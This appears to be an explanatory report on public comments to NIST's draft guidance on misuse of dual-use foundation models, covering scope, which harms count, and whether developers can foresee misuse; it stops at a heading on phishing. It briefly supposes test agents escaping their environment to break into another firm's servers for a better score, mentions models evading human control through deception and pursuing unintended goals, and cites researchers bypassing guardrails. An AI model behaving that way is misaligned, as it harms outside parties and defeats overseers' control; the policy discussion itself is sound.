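# Public comments on NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models

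## The draft guidance and who commented on it

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is draft guidance on how organisations that build large AI models can keep others from using those models to cause deliberate harm. Its author is the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. US AISI published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Between the two drafts, companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to NIST about which harms the guidance should cover, whom it should address and how demanding it could reasonably be.

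The drafts go back to Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in which President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for testing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, calls the guidelines "voluntary best practices", so no developer has to follow them and no agency can fine one that doesn't. A developer may also pursue the same goals by other means. In the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), US AISI suggests only that such a developer document its methods and explain why they work at least as well. Even so, a legislature, a court or a large customer may later adopt the guidelines as the standard for what a careful developer does.

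### The terms

The executive order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can serve many purposes. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and escaping human control through deception. A large language model that finds security holes well enough to help both a bank's engineers and thieves would clearly qualify, even if its developer had trained it to refuse requests from thieves. A small image generator falls outside the definition, although NIST notes that people can misuse those too.

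US AISI uses "foundation model" inconsistently in the draft. The first sentence uses it as short for "dual-use foundation model", but the glossary definition leaves out the part about danger. The practices would apply to every large general-purpose model under the glossary's definition, but only to the dangerous ones under the introduction's.

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and it combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. An example of misuse is a fraudster having a chatbot write thousands of convincing scam letters. The guidance leaves errors, such as a chatbot giving a lawyer an invented court case, to other NIST documents.

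The initial developer is the organisation that first builds the model. Meta is the initial developer of the Llama models, and a hospital that adapts Llama to summarise patient notes is a downstream actor. Llama is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that define the model) and run it on their own machines. A developer can instead keep the weights private and let customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers. A developer can monitor an API and shut it off, but has very little control over weights that others have already copied.

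A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes. In an appendix to the first draft, NIST sorts safeguards into five groups: changing how the model is trained (such as by filtering dangerous biological data out of the training set), detecting and blocking misuse, limiting access to the model's capabilities, limiting access to its weights, and stopping development when nothing else is enough.

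### What the first draft contains

US AISI built the first draft in four layers. An objective is an "aspirational outcome". Under each objective stand several practices, which are suggested ways of reaching it, and under each practice stand recommendations, which describe what usually makes that practice effective. The last layer is documentation: records that the developer could share with the public or with selected parties to show what it did. There are seven objectives and 21 practices:

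1. Anticipate potential misuse risk: before building a model, work out who might misuse it and how, and estimate its abilities from those of similar models.
2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk: decide what level of risk is unacceptable and draw up a roadmap for staying below it.
3. Manage the risks of model theft: protect the weights from thieves and insiders, and adjust or halt development until that protection is good enough.
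4. Measure misuse risk: test the model's dangerous capabilities and have red teams, testers who play the attacker, try to get past the safeguards.
5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models: widen access only when the risk is within the organisation's own tolerance.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment: watch for misuse, respond to incidents, protect staff and outside researchers who report problems, and pay bounties for flaws.
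7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk: publish regular reports, disclose risk practices to independent parties and send incidents to shared databases.

Practice 1.1 is typical of the level of detail. US AISI suggests there that a developer keep a list of threat profiles covering the significant ways in which malicious people might misuse the model. Three recommendations follow:

- For each profile, name the capability that causes concern, the kind of person or group who might exploit it, and the malicious task they might accomplish with it.
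- Consider the misuse risks that are already known, including weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery of real people (NCII).
- Consider asking outside experts to look for gaps in the list, possibly by giving them access to the model for open-ended experiments.

The documentation for the practice consists of the list of profiles, an account of how the developer chose them and judged their coverage sufficient, and a description of the experts who took part. A profile might combine a model's ability to write working attack code, a criminal gang of modest skill, and the task of locking a hospital out of its records. All three have to be specific because later practices build on them. The developer estimates the harm if the gang succeeds in Practice 1.2, and sets a risk threshold for that profile in Practice 2.1,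 which is a level of risk the developer treats as unacceptable.

Companies had already adopted some of these practices as policy. In the note to the list of threat profiles, NIST cites the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Magic. This helps explain why the practices fit some developers more easily than others. A company that sells access through an API can adopt nearly all of them. US AISI acknowledges in several places that developers who have released their models' weights will need other ways to monitor or respond to misuse, but it mostly doesn't specify them.

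### The timetable

The first draft came out on 26 July 2024. It was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced on the 270th day after the executive order, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST formally invited comments on 8 August in its *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), with a deadline of 9 September, 45 days after the draft's release.

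In the notice NIST welcomed input on every aspect of the draft and added five optional questions:

- What practical challenges stand in the way of the objectives?
- How does misuse risk differ with the way a developer releases a model, and between text, images and audio?
- What part should real-world monitoring play in assessing risk?
- How can developers document their work usefully without giving away trade secrets?
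- How can developers and their partners along the supply chain work together?

The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared on 15 January 2025, about four months after the first comment period closed. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) opened another round of comments the same day, with a deadline of 15 March.

### Who wrote in

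NIST says "more than 70" experts from industry, universities and civil society were among those who commented on the first draft. The number of letters may be different, since one letter can have several authors. At least nineteen letters, or their senders' summaries of them, are on the open web. These are only part of what NIST received, and they come disproportionately from organisations that regularly publish their policy work, so a count of the opinions in them would be a poor guide to opinion across all the comments.

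The groups with the most immediate stake are those that build or promote open models. If monitoring users and withdrawing access come to define responsible conduct, a developer who publishes weights will look irresponsible however careful it has been. These groups also stood to gain official recognition that openness has safety benefits of its own. One of them, the AI Alliance, describes itself as a community of companies, universities and nonprofits devoted to open innovation in AI, though it adds that its letter does not reflect the views of any particular member. Another is Mozilla (2024), which began in 1998 as an open-source software project and develops the Firefox browser. In a post about its letter, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Mozilla takes the draft to be chiefly about closed models from large technology companies. The AI Alliance writes that NIST "mandates"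 one practice, which is wrong because the guidance is voluntary, but the word suggests that the Alliance expected others to read the draft as binding.

Trade bodies represent firms with different interests in the guidance, since some of their members build models and many more buy them. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has nearly 400 member companies, from academic publishers to digital platforms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) lobbies for American business in general. BSA, a software industry group, lists IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere among its members. A single federal reference document could help these firms by sparing them inconsistent rules, and the Chamber explicitly asks for harmonisation. They worry about extra work for developers and the exposure of sensitive information, and the Chamber wants NIST to make clear that it is not asking companies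 to publish their documentation.

A few think tanks that follow technology policy, including TechFreedom (2024), commented on the draft with innovation or open source in mind. The Center for Data Innovation was friendly to the draft in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and asked, among other things, for a mechanism for reporting incidents. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), a research centre at George Mason University, wrote in their own name and complained that US AISI had treated open-source AI as an afterthought. None of these commenters would have to carry out the practices, but they have a stake in the direction of policy and in whether a document about misuse becomes a first step towards restricting who may release a model.

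Academic researchers have a practical interest in the guidance. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) both welcome the draft. Scholars who study the weaknesses of commercial models risk losing their accounts or being sued, and in Practice 6.4 US AISI suggests that developers promise not to take either step against researchers acting in good faith. Many scholars also depend on open weights, because they cannot examine the inner workings of a model they can reach only through an API. Guidance that protected outside testing but discouraged open release would therefore help these scholars in one way and hurt them in another.

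The safety and governance groups that commented included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, which produced *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues. Comments also came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works on the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities, and from the Center for AI Policy, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a member of US AISI's own research consortium. These groups mostly want developers to do more, and a NIST document gives them something official to point to when they ask. But if the document is weak, developers can cite it as proof that they have done enough. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accept the focus on malicious users but call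 for later guidance on accidents and on models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Some of these groups had already informed the guidance, since US AISI cites research from GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Stanford in the notes to the first draft.

Civil liberties groups had reasons to argue both for and against monitoring users for misuse. EPIC, a Washington research centre founded in 1994 to defend privacy, submitted *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which works on civil rights and liberties in the digital age, sent a joint letter with Data & Society (2024). A developer that scans conversations for misuse also watches users who have done nothing wrong, and US AISI tells developers to protect privacy as they monitor. But a developer that does not look will miss people who use its model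 to harass or exploit others. The scope of the guidance also matters to these groups, because the first draft leaves out bias and discrimination. The Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning policy institute, asks instead for safety recommendations written specifically for third parties.

Specialists in biological risk are a small group, but their field covers one of the harms at the top of US AISI's list. The main comment from this group is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Guidance that is precise about pathogens could make the centre's expertise part of routine practice at AI companies, most of which employ few biologists. Overly broad guidance could hinder legitimate biological research, and companies might not test for the worst outcomes if the guidance is too vague.

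### Who is missing, and how NIST replied

We found no letter on the first draft from Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic or IBM in its own name, or from Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models. BSA represented some of these companies, and any of them may have filed a letter that is available only in the federal docket. Hugging Face (2024) did publish a letter to a related consultation on open weights run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. Developers may have been reluctant to comment because US AISI would not accept confidential comments, so they could not support their case with unpublished test results without revealing them to competitors.

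NIST had promised to post all relevant comments on its own website and on regulations.gov, the federal government's site for public consultations. For another 2024 draft, its profile of generative AI risks (NIST AI 600-1), NIST published a list of commenters that included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No similar list for AI 800-1 has been found.

The announcement of the second draft does contain a short account of what changed, though not a point-by-point reply. NIST lists five updates:

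- a new appendix on methods for measuring misuse risk;
- two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cybersecurity;
- more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible;
- changes to make the guidelines proportionate and useful for developers of open models;
- additional material for other actors in the supply chain, with developers still the main audience.

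NIST had not asked about marginal risk in its five questions, but the AI Alliance and the Chamber had both asked for it by name. Letters like theirs therefore probably had some effect, though others may have asked for the same thing, and NIST does not credit any change to a particular commenter. The AI Alliance states on its website that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

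## Which harms the guidance should cover

The first draft covers harms that result from deliberate misuse of a dual-use foundation model and threaten what NIST calls "public safety", which includes security, the economy and public health. US AISI opens with a list of such misuses: helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling cyber attacks, aiding "deception and obfuscation", and generating CSAM and NCII. The list is open-ended because people keep finding new ways to misuse models.

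In the scope section, US AISI says bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident invention of false statements) are important risks that the document does not address. An endnote also excludes accidental harm to public safety and smaller specialised models, "such as some generative image models". US AISI still wants developers to manage all of these, using other guidance.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) don't fit easily within the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition doesn't mention them, and a fake nude of a schoolteacher harms her rather than the economy or national security. The US AI Safety Institute included them as "current harms", alongside emerging ones such as a novel biological weapon. But once the guidance covers harm to individuals, it's harder to explain why it leaves out other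 deliberate harms to individuals, such as harassment of members of a minority.

### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a man uses an image generator with two billion parameters to make fake nudes of a colleague. He acts deliberately and NCII is on the list of harms, but the guidance isn't addressed to the model's developer because the model is too small. If he made the same picture with a very large general-purpose model, the guidance would apply to that model's developer. One of US AISI's example safeguards is removing known CSAM and NCII from training data, which is at least as useful to the maker of a small image generator as to the maker of a large language model. The smaller developer could choose to follow the voluntary guidance, but has no prompt to do so because it is meant for others.

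The size cutoff also gives odd results in biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security applies the definition to ESM3, a family of protein-design models released in June 2024. The largest has 98 billion parameters and clearly meets the cutoff of "at least tens of billions". The others have 7 billion and 1.8 billion, and the version anyone can download is a modified form of the smallest. On a strict reading, the guidance covers the largest model but not the one with open weights. ESM3's developers removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the open version. The centre commends this but points out that others could train the model further on their own data.

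It's also debatable whether a protein model is "applicable across a wide range of contexts", as the definition requires, since proteins could be seen as a single context. The centre replies that a language model is likewise limited to language, and that ESM3 is just as versatile within biology, with possible uses in medicine, basic research and clean energy. It asks US AISI to state explicitly that large biological models are covered, but admits that no public study has measured how much misuse risk such models add.

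The guidance covers a model only if it is dangerous and also exceeds a parameter cutoff. Anyone can check a parameter count before testing begins, and the cutoff spares many small developers and university labs from reading a document written for large companies. But it works badly where a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. For example, it would exclude a small model that was extremely good at designing pathogens.

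Errors are easier to classify. If a chatbot hallucinates and tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, the guidance doesn't cover that error. The first draft does apply if someone uses the same chatbot to write thousands of false dosage leaflets under a hospital's letterhead, because that is deception and endangers public health.

The last case is an AI agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, such as running programs or sending emails. If a company asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the customer records, nobody has misused anything, and the endnote on accidents excludes the harm. Yet US AISI wants developers to measure the ability to act on a computer system when a hacker might exploit it. The same ability can cause both accidents and misuse, but the guidance covers only misuse.

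### Bias, rights and social harms

CDT and Data & Society argue most fully that the guidance should cover bias, discrimination and hallucination. They argue first that people can cause these harms deliberately. A malicious user might exploit a model's biases, or retrain it, to spread stereotypes or to discriminate in handing out resources. They cite researchers who got past a model's guardrails by interfering with how it picks each next word. The researchers could then get answers to requests such as one for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. The two groups also cite Russia's use of social media to stir up social divisions before the 2016 US election.

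The case for covering deliberate discrimination is hard to rebut under the draft's own definition of misuse. US AISI defines misuse by what the user intends, and a person who sets out to discriminate intends harm just as a hacker does. The evidence is weaker than this reasoning, because the researchers showed that a model would comply but not that anyone suffered as a result. However, US AISI doesn't require proof of past injury for biological weapons either.

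CDT and Data & Society also argue that developers can't manage the listed harms without considering bias. NCII disproportionately affects women and LGBTQ+ people, and different age groups fall for different phishing scams. Automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate than other images, so a carelessly built tool against NCII might fail some of the people who most need it. This argument supports a smaller change than the first one does, because a developer can find out who the victims are and test how well its filters work for them without the guidance covering every form of bias.

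EPIC makes a similar request on more technical grounds. It would treat misuse as an extension of ordinary AI risk, not as a separate kind of risk that needs its own objectives and practices. Its examples include attackers who exploit a model's biases to reconstruct its parameters or training data, and attackers who plant a bias in a financial model to destabilise markets. EPIC wants developers to include data breaches and planted biases in their threat profiles, and red teams to look for leaks of personal information.

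Several of EPIC's points concern attacks on a model, whereas US AISI is mostly concerned with attacks that people carry out using one. For example, someone who plants a bias in a bank's model hurts the bank's customers without using any dangerous ability of the model. EPIC cites NIST's separate taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks of this kind. But two of EPIC's points fit the draft guidance. Reconstructing a model's parameters is a form of model theft, which the guidance addresses in its own objective. And if bias distorts a model's test results, a developer may miss risks that US AISI wants it to measure.

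The Center for American Progress describes the executive order as a landmark for "safety and equity", which suggests some sympathy with these groups. But the recommendation it highlights is about third parties, and much of its letter is based on its own earlier report about companies that build products on other companies' models. The recommendation would have the guidance address more people without changing the list of harms.

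### Accidents and unintended goals

MIRI (2024) is content to leave accidents and misalignment (a model's pursuit of unintended goals) to later guidance, but doesn't think these risks are fully separate from misuse. A malicious user may run a powerful model without proper security or use it to speed up unsafe AI development, and either would make an accident more likely.

MIRI is also wary of simply extending the misuse guidance to cover misalignment. It fears that developers will use unprincipled arguments to claim that they are within their own risk thresholds, and that such arguments will then become standard for misalignment, where they would be "even less valid". Developers assessing misuse can at least study criminals and their past actions, but they have much less evidence about what a more capable model might do of its own accord.

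Johns Hopkins is less willing to wait, and asks US AISI either to add "accidental misuse" to the guidance or to put the word "deliberate" in the title and write a second document about accidents. The phrase "accidental misuse" is the centre's own and contradicts US AISI's definition of misuse. The centre also complains that the exclusion of accidents was "buried" in a note.

The centre's main argument is that NIST's guidance could lead developers to run more hazardous experiments. An expert can judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous by reading it, but a biological model may produce a protein sequence whose effects nobody can be sure of without making the protein in a laboratory. A developer that feels under pressure to confirm a worrying result might therefore run a hazardous experiment. The centre recommends using harmless substitutes and complying with the federal policy on dangerous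 pathogen research.

The centre also makes the legal argument that the executive order didn't require US AISI to limit the guidance to misuse. In the passage US AISI was carrying out, the president asked for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of models and did not restrict them to deliberate harm. The limit may still be a good choice, but US AISI has to defend it on other grounds.

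### One document or several

The obvious reply to all of these requests, made by both NIST and a critic of its first draft, is that one document can't cover everything. In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society wrote that leaving out bias, discrimination and hallucination "would be a significant failure". Six months later the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), writing alone, called it "impractical for a single document to cover every type of risk" and thanked US AISI for being explicit about the limits. It still pointed out that the second draft offers no help with improper bias, unlawful discrimination or accidental harm.

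CDT attaches the condition that developers shouldn't take a risk's exclusion as permission to ignore it. It refers them to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the accompanying profile of generative AI risks. It adds that much of the misuse guidance is useful for other risks too, because planning ahead, testing thoroughly before release and monitoring afterwards would be sensible for almost any of them.

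This is a good reply on bias and hallucination. A threat profile starts with a malicious person, so it is poorly suited to finding out why a chatbot gives wrong doses. NIST's other publications at least have a more suitable starting point. The reply is a weaker answer to MIRI and Johns Hopkins, which want detailed guidance on accidents involving very capable models. US AISI can only refer developers to the same general framework and profile for those accidents, and if general documents were enough, misuse wouldn't have needed its own guidance either.

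### Ranking the harms

Johns Hopkins wants the guidance to cover accidents too, but it also wants developers to concentrate on fewer biological risks. It thinks developers cannot feasibly test a model for every biological accident or crime the model might contribute to. The few published tests covered only language models and relied on differing assumptions about which threats mattered. The centre thinks that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too ambiguous to be much use.

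It proposes that developers first test for two dangers:

- a model makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or that survive only in laboratories;
- a model makes it much easier to create new pathogens, or new variants of existing ones, that could start a pandemic in people, animals or plants.

The centre calls these a minimum and doesn't claim that smaller attacks are unimportant. It puts them first because there may be little chance of containing a pandemic once it has begun. It writes that a biosecurity assessment should focus on whether the model makes such an event more likely "regardless of human intent". The centre would sort harms by size instead of using US AISI's division by motive.

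If harms beyond biology were also ranked by size, which the centre does not propose, a developer with a small safety team might never get to NCII, because any single case does far less harm than a pandemic. But people are already making these images, while an AI-assisted pandemic has yet to happen. A ranking that gave more weight to likelihood would place NCII higher.

Two other commenters ask for different distinctions. SIIA objects that the first draft presumes dual-use models are uniform. The Center for Data Innovation asks US AISI to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. Its reasoning is presumably that a developer can list most of the dangers of a drug-design model in advance, while a chatbot's dangers depend on who is talking to it and why. Under either change, US AISI would keep every harm on the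 list but no longer give the same advice about all of them.

### What the second draft changed

US AISI kept the limit to deliberate misuse in the second draft and reworded much of what surrounds it.

| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Models "deliberately misused to cause harm" | The same, with "to public safety or national security" added |
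| Opening list | CBRN weapons; cyber attacks; deception and obfuscation; CSAM and NCII | CBRN weapons; cyber attacks; "harmful or dangerous content", such as CSAM and NCII |
| Exclusions named in the scope section | Bias, discrimination, hallucination | None by name; the document "does not address all important risks" |
| Smaller specialised models | Out, with image generators as an example | Out, with no example |
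| Accidents | Out, in an endnote | Out, in a footnote to the scope section |
| Examples for threat profiles | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, CSAM, NCII | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks |
| Appendices on particular harms | None | Chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |

The first draft already focused on public safety, but in the second draft NIST puts it in the opening lines and adds national security. This may be because the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, which the second draft cites, directing US AISI to write guidance of this sort. The scope section also now limits the document to marginal risk.

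Removing "deception and obfuscation" probably changes what the guidance covers. The executive order uses a similar phrase to describe a model that escapes human control by deceiving people. In the first draft, US AISI used it to describe something a model helps people do, which clearly left room for disinformation, one of the deliberate harms that CDT and Data & Society wanted the draft to cover. In the second draft, the phrase appears only where US AISI quotes the order's definition. A campaign of invented news stories would now have to qualify as "harmful or dangerous content" to be covered.

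No practice in the main text of the second draft deals with deliberate discrimination, and CDT reads the draft as offering no help with it. But two edits, taken together, could be read as bringing it within the guidance. CSAM and NCII used to be a separate item on the list and are now examples of a wider category, which could also include incitement against a minority. US AISI has also stopped naming bias and discrimination among the things it doesn't address.

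The edits seem to give CSAM and NCII less attention. Both remain in scope, but the examples for writing threat profiles are now weapons and cyber attacks, and only those two subjects have an appendix. A developer working from the examples could easily write a list of threats that omits sexual imagery. CDT evidently still expects profiles that cover it, because it recommends that social scientists help write them by studying how people typically make and spread these images.

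Of these changes, only the appendices and the emphasis on marginal risk are among the five updates NIST announced. So NIST's reasons for dropping deception, and for removing CSAM and NCII from the examples, aren't public.

### Agents that nobody misused

In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation also asked US AISI to address multi-agent systems, "where misuse can cascade through networks". Someone might trick one agent into following a malicious instruction, which it might then pass to others. This is still misuse, because a malicious person starts the chain, but the guidance's practices are less suited to it, since they mostly have a developer assess one model at a time.

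The government considered agents separately. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly US AISI, asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In its response, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, went further than the Center for Data Innovation. It argued that agents can cause harm through their interactions even when each one follows its rules, and that monitoring them individually cannot detect this. Agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way at once. These harms can occur without malicious intent, so guidance on misuse would not cover them.

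Limiting the guidance to misuse is harder to defend when a developer's own agents cause the harm. For example, agents that a company is testing for hacking ability could escape the test environment and break into another firm's servers because doing so improves their score.

There is no malicious user here, and the developer didn't want its agents to attack outsiders. Both of US AISI's drafts cover only harm that people use models to cause on purpose, so such a break-in would count as an accident and be out of scope. The model itself would very likely be in scope, since the executive order's definition covers strong hacking ability and the evasion of human control.

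Some of the practices would be useful even when nobody is misusing the model. A developer that measures its model's hacking ability, as US AISI recommends, learns something about what the model might do unprompted. Plans for responding to incidents are useful whoever caused the incident. In both drafts, the objective on measurement includes a warning to avoid causing harm while testing dangerous abilities, which is the danger in this case. But the practices under that objective are about getting accurate results, and they don't explain how to keep a test away from other people's systems. Johns Hopkins raised a similar concern about laboratories, where a test could cause an accident.

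The limit is still defensible, because CAISI's inquiry could lead to a separate document that treats agents properly. But a company needs the same protection against a break-in whether a criminal or a runaway test causes it, and the developer has to examine the same abilities in both cases. US AISI could have addressed much of this by asking developers to write at least one threat profile in which the model acts without instructions, though it would have had to give up a definition of misuse that depends on someone's intention.

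## Whether developers can anticipate misuse

To write a threat profile, a developer has to predict what a model will be able to do, who will want to do harm with it and how they will go about it. In the first draft, NIST wants this work to begin before the model exists. Under Objective 1 the developer lists threat profiles, assesses the damage if each one came true, and estimates the planned model's dangerous abilities from those of existing models. Yet in Section 3, just before the objectives, NIST gives seven reasons why misuse is hard to foresee and measure:

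1. People can apply a foundation model in many fields, including some its developer never considered.
2. A model's score on one task may reveal little about its ability at another, even when the two look related.
3. More data, computing power or parameters often improve a model, but nobody can say precisely how much they add to any given risk.
4. A dangerous ability in a test may not lead to harm, because many attacks also need equipment or a way to distribute a weapon, and criminals may already have better tools.
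5. Developers lack good ways to check whether safeguards hold up under real conditions.
6. Few people know enough about some threats, such as chemical and biological weapons, and they may guard what they know.
7. Testers can't easily imitate criminals, who may have more time or rarer skills, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.

NIST asks organisations to "take appropriate steps to address these challenges", but the practices only sometimes explain which steps. NIST describes the relationship between scale and risk as uncertain, and a few pages later says developers should forecast a new model's abilities by comparing it with existing ones. A developer might reasonably wonder how accurate the forecast has to be. MIRI welcomed the effort to make developers consider the challenges, while groups closer to industry saw them as a reason to ask less of developers.

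### The argument that developers can't

No single letter makes the sceptical argument in full, but several letters together support something like this:

1. A foundation model has an open-ended range of uses, so nobody can list all the ways to misuse it.
2. Whether a use is harmful depends on its context, which the developer usually can't see.
3. The methods for measuring misuse risk are immature.
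4. Therefore developers can't do what Objective 1 asks.

The AI Alliance writes that a developer "cannot feasibly anticipate all possible use cases". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asks whether NIST's list of harms is complete or whether developers must also analyse "as-yet undefined risks".

Objective 1 doesn't require developers to list every possible use of a model, which nobody could do. NIST describes the objective as identifying the most significant expected risks, and in Practice 1.1 it asks for profiles of the "significant" ways to misuse a model. Developers can identify these without anticipating every use. The AI Alliance concedes this near the end of its letter, where it says that developers of open models "can and should" identify the most significant risks. It asks NIST to help by naming the areas they should focus on.

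ICLE's complaint is harder to dismiss, because NIST asks developers to explain why they judged their list of profiles adequate but gives no test of adequacy. This leaves cautious developers unsure when to stop looking and lets careless ones stop early.

The letters support the claim about context less well. The AI Alliance compares summarising a restaurant's lunch options with summarising potential threats from a terrorist organisation, which is the same task with a very different risk. But the risk differs mainly because a mistake about terrorists would matter more, and the guidance doesn't cover mistakes. In deliberate misuse, the missing context is usually the user's intention. A firm that builds an app on the model may know better than the developer what its customers normally do, but a fraudster won't tell either of them his plans.

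A user's intention also matters more for some abilities than for others. Someone who wants help finding weaknesses in a computer network may own the network or may be planning to break in, but detailed help with reviving an extinct virus is dangerous almost regardless of who receives it. The Center for Data Innovation's distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks could be useful here. NIST could ask for detailed forecasts when the ability itself is dangerous, and rely more on monitoring when the danger depends on the user.

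SIIA (2024) thinks foresight also depends on the type of model. It lists architecture, training methods and applications as relevant features, and calls the degree of openness "fundamental to the ability to foresee misuse risk". Openness makes some predictions harder and others easier. A company that runs an API can study how people abused its last model, which a developer who published the weights mostly can't do. But Schuett and colleagues at GovAI point out that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't undo the release. The developer can therefore assume before release that malicious people will have the model without safeguards, whereas the API company has to guess how often such people will get past its safeguards.

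Almost nobody disputes that the methods are immature. SIIA says the work is in its infancy, and Schuett and colleagues say the same of model evaluation and risk estimation. They give the example of WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. A model might score well on it because it has memorised the questions. Even a model with real knowledge might be of little help to a terrorist who can't extract or use it.

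The AI Alliance adds that a model learns its behaviour from data, so no program code specifies how it will respond to a given input. A developer therefore can't find out what the model will do by reading the code. But the Alliance also cites existing work, including AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers, and Aurora-M, a multilingual model further trained on human-reviewed safety instructions. These examples suggest that developers can already test for some kinds of misuse, but are less useful for Objective 1, because a developer can't put AttaQ's questions to a model it hasn't built.

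Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because NIST doesn't ask for an accurate forecast. Under Practice 1.3, the developer compares the planned model with similar ones and assesses how uncertain the comparison is. If the forecast is uncertain and the risk might be significant, the developer should consider measuring the model's abilities periodically during development. A developer whose forecast turned out badly wrong could have done all of this. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that forecasts will often be wrong and that developers shouldn't base large decisions on them alone.

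### What to do about immature methods

The AI Alliance wants NIST to recommend research into safety protocols instead of assuming that developers can apply protocols that don't exist. It complains that NIST expects developers to measure threat profiles without explaining how to develop them or which to prioritize.

Schuett and colleagues notice the same gap and ask NIST to fill it. Because there are no established best practices, they think it would be useful for NIST to suggest whether estimates should be numerical, who should make them and how to combine them. They also propose that developers validate their threat profiles and capability estimates through monitoring after release, threat modelling and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. They would let developers of less capable models write fewer and less detailed profiles.

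Schuett and colleagues can point to what companies already do, which is to describe the threats first and then use uplift studies and risk thresholds to define capability levels. They call this process "somewhat unstructured". They don't offer a record of successful forecasts, and companies' use of the process doesn't show that it works.

The disagreement seems to be about whether a rough estimate is better than none. A company about to train a large model has to decide how much security and testing to pay for, so it will rely on some guess about the model even if it never writes the guess down. Writing it down lets others check it later. But a written estimate can look more reliable than it is, and MIRI fears that developers will use poor arguments to claim that their risks are acceptable. Schuett and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a developer releases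 a model, although they want developers to make them.

As a compromise, SIIA asks US AISI to provide technical guidance on every practice and, where none exists, to call the practice "aspirational" and indicate what guidance might follow. Abbate and Lekas, who signed SIIA's letter, write in an article about it that this would separate recommendations that depend on future research from those that developers can reasonably use today. Part of SIIA's concern is that lawmakers may turn the practices into legal requirements.

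An "aspirational" label would help a small company decide where to spend its time. But most practices combine easy steps with hard ones. For example, a developer can already name the criminals who are likely to misuse a model, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are to succeed. If NIST called the whole practice aspirational, developers would have an excuse to skip the easy steps too. NIST would therefore have to label individual recommendations, as Abbate and Lekas suggest, and update the labels as methods improved. Developers might also read "aspirational" as "ignore for now", especially in a document that is already voluntary.

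ICLE would prefer to avoid most forecasting. Ideally, it writes, AI regulation would deal with "empirically observed harms", and the next best thing would be a framework limited to the real-world harms that people actually anticipate. It recommends treating regulation as a "discovery process", in which regulators assume they may be wrong and use what they learn to revise the rules. (ICLE writes as if the voluntary guidance were regulation.)

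Waiting for evidence is reasonable with scams, because there are many of them, each does limited damage, and investigators can learn from each one. It is a poor approach to engineered pandemics, because the first one could kill a great many people. ICLE also accepts that developers may have a duty to take reasonable measures against "foreseeable risks", depending on how much control they have over users. That duty makes sense only if developers can foresee some misuse.

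### The second draft's method, applied to phishing

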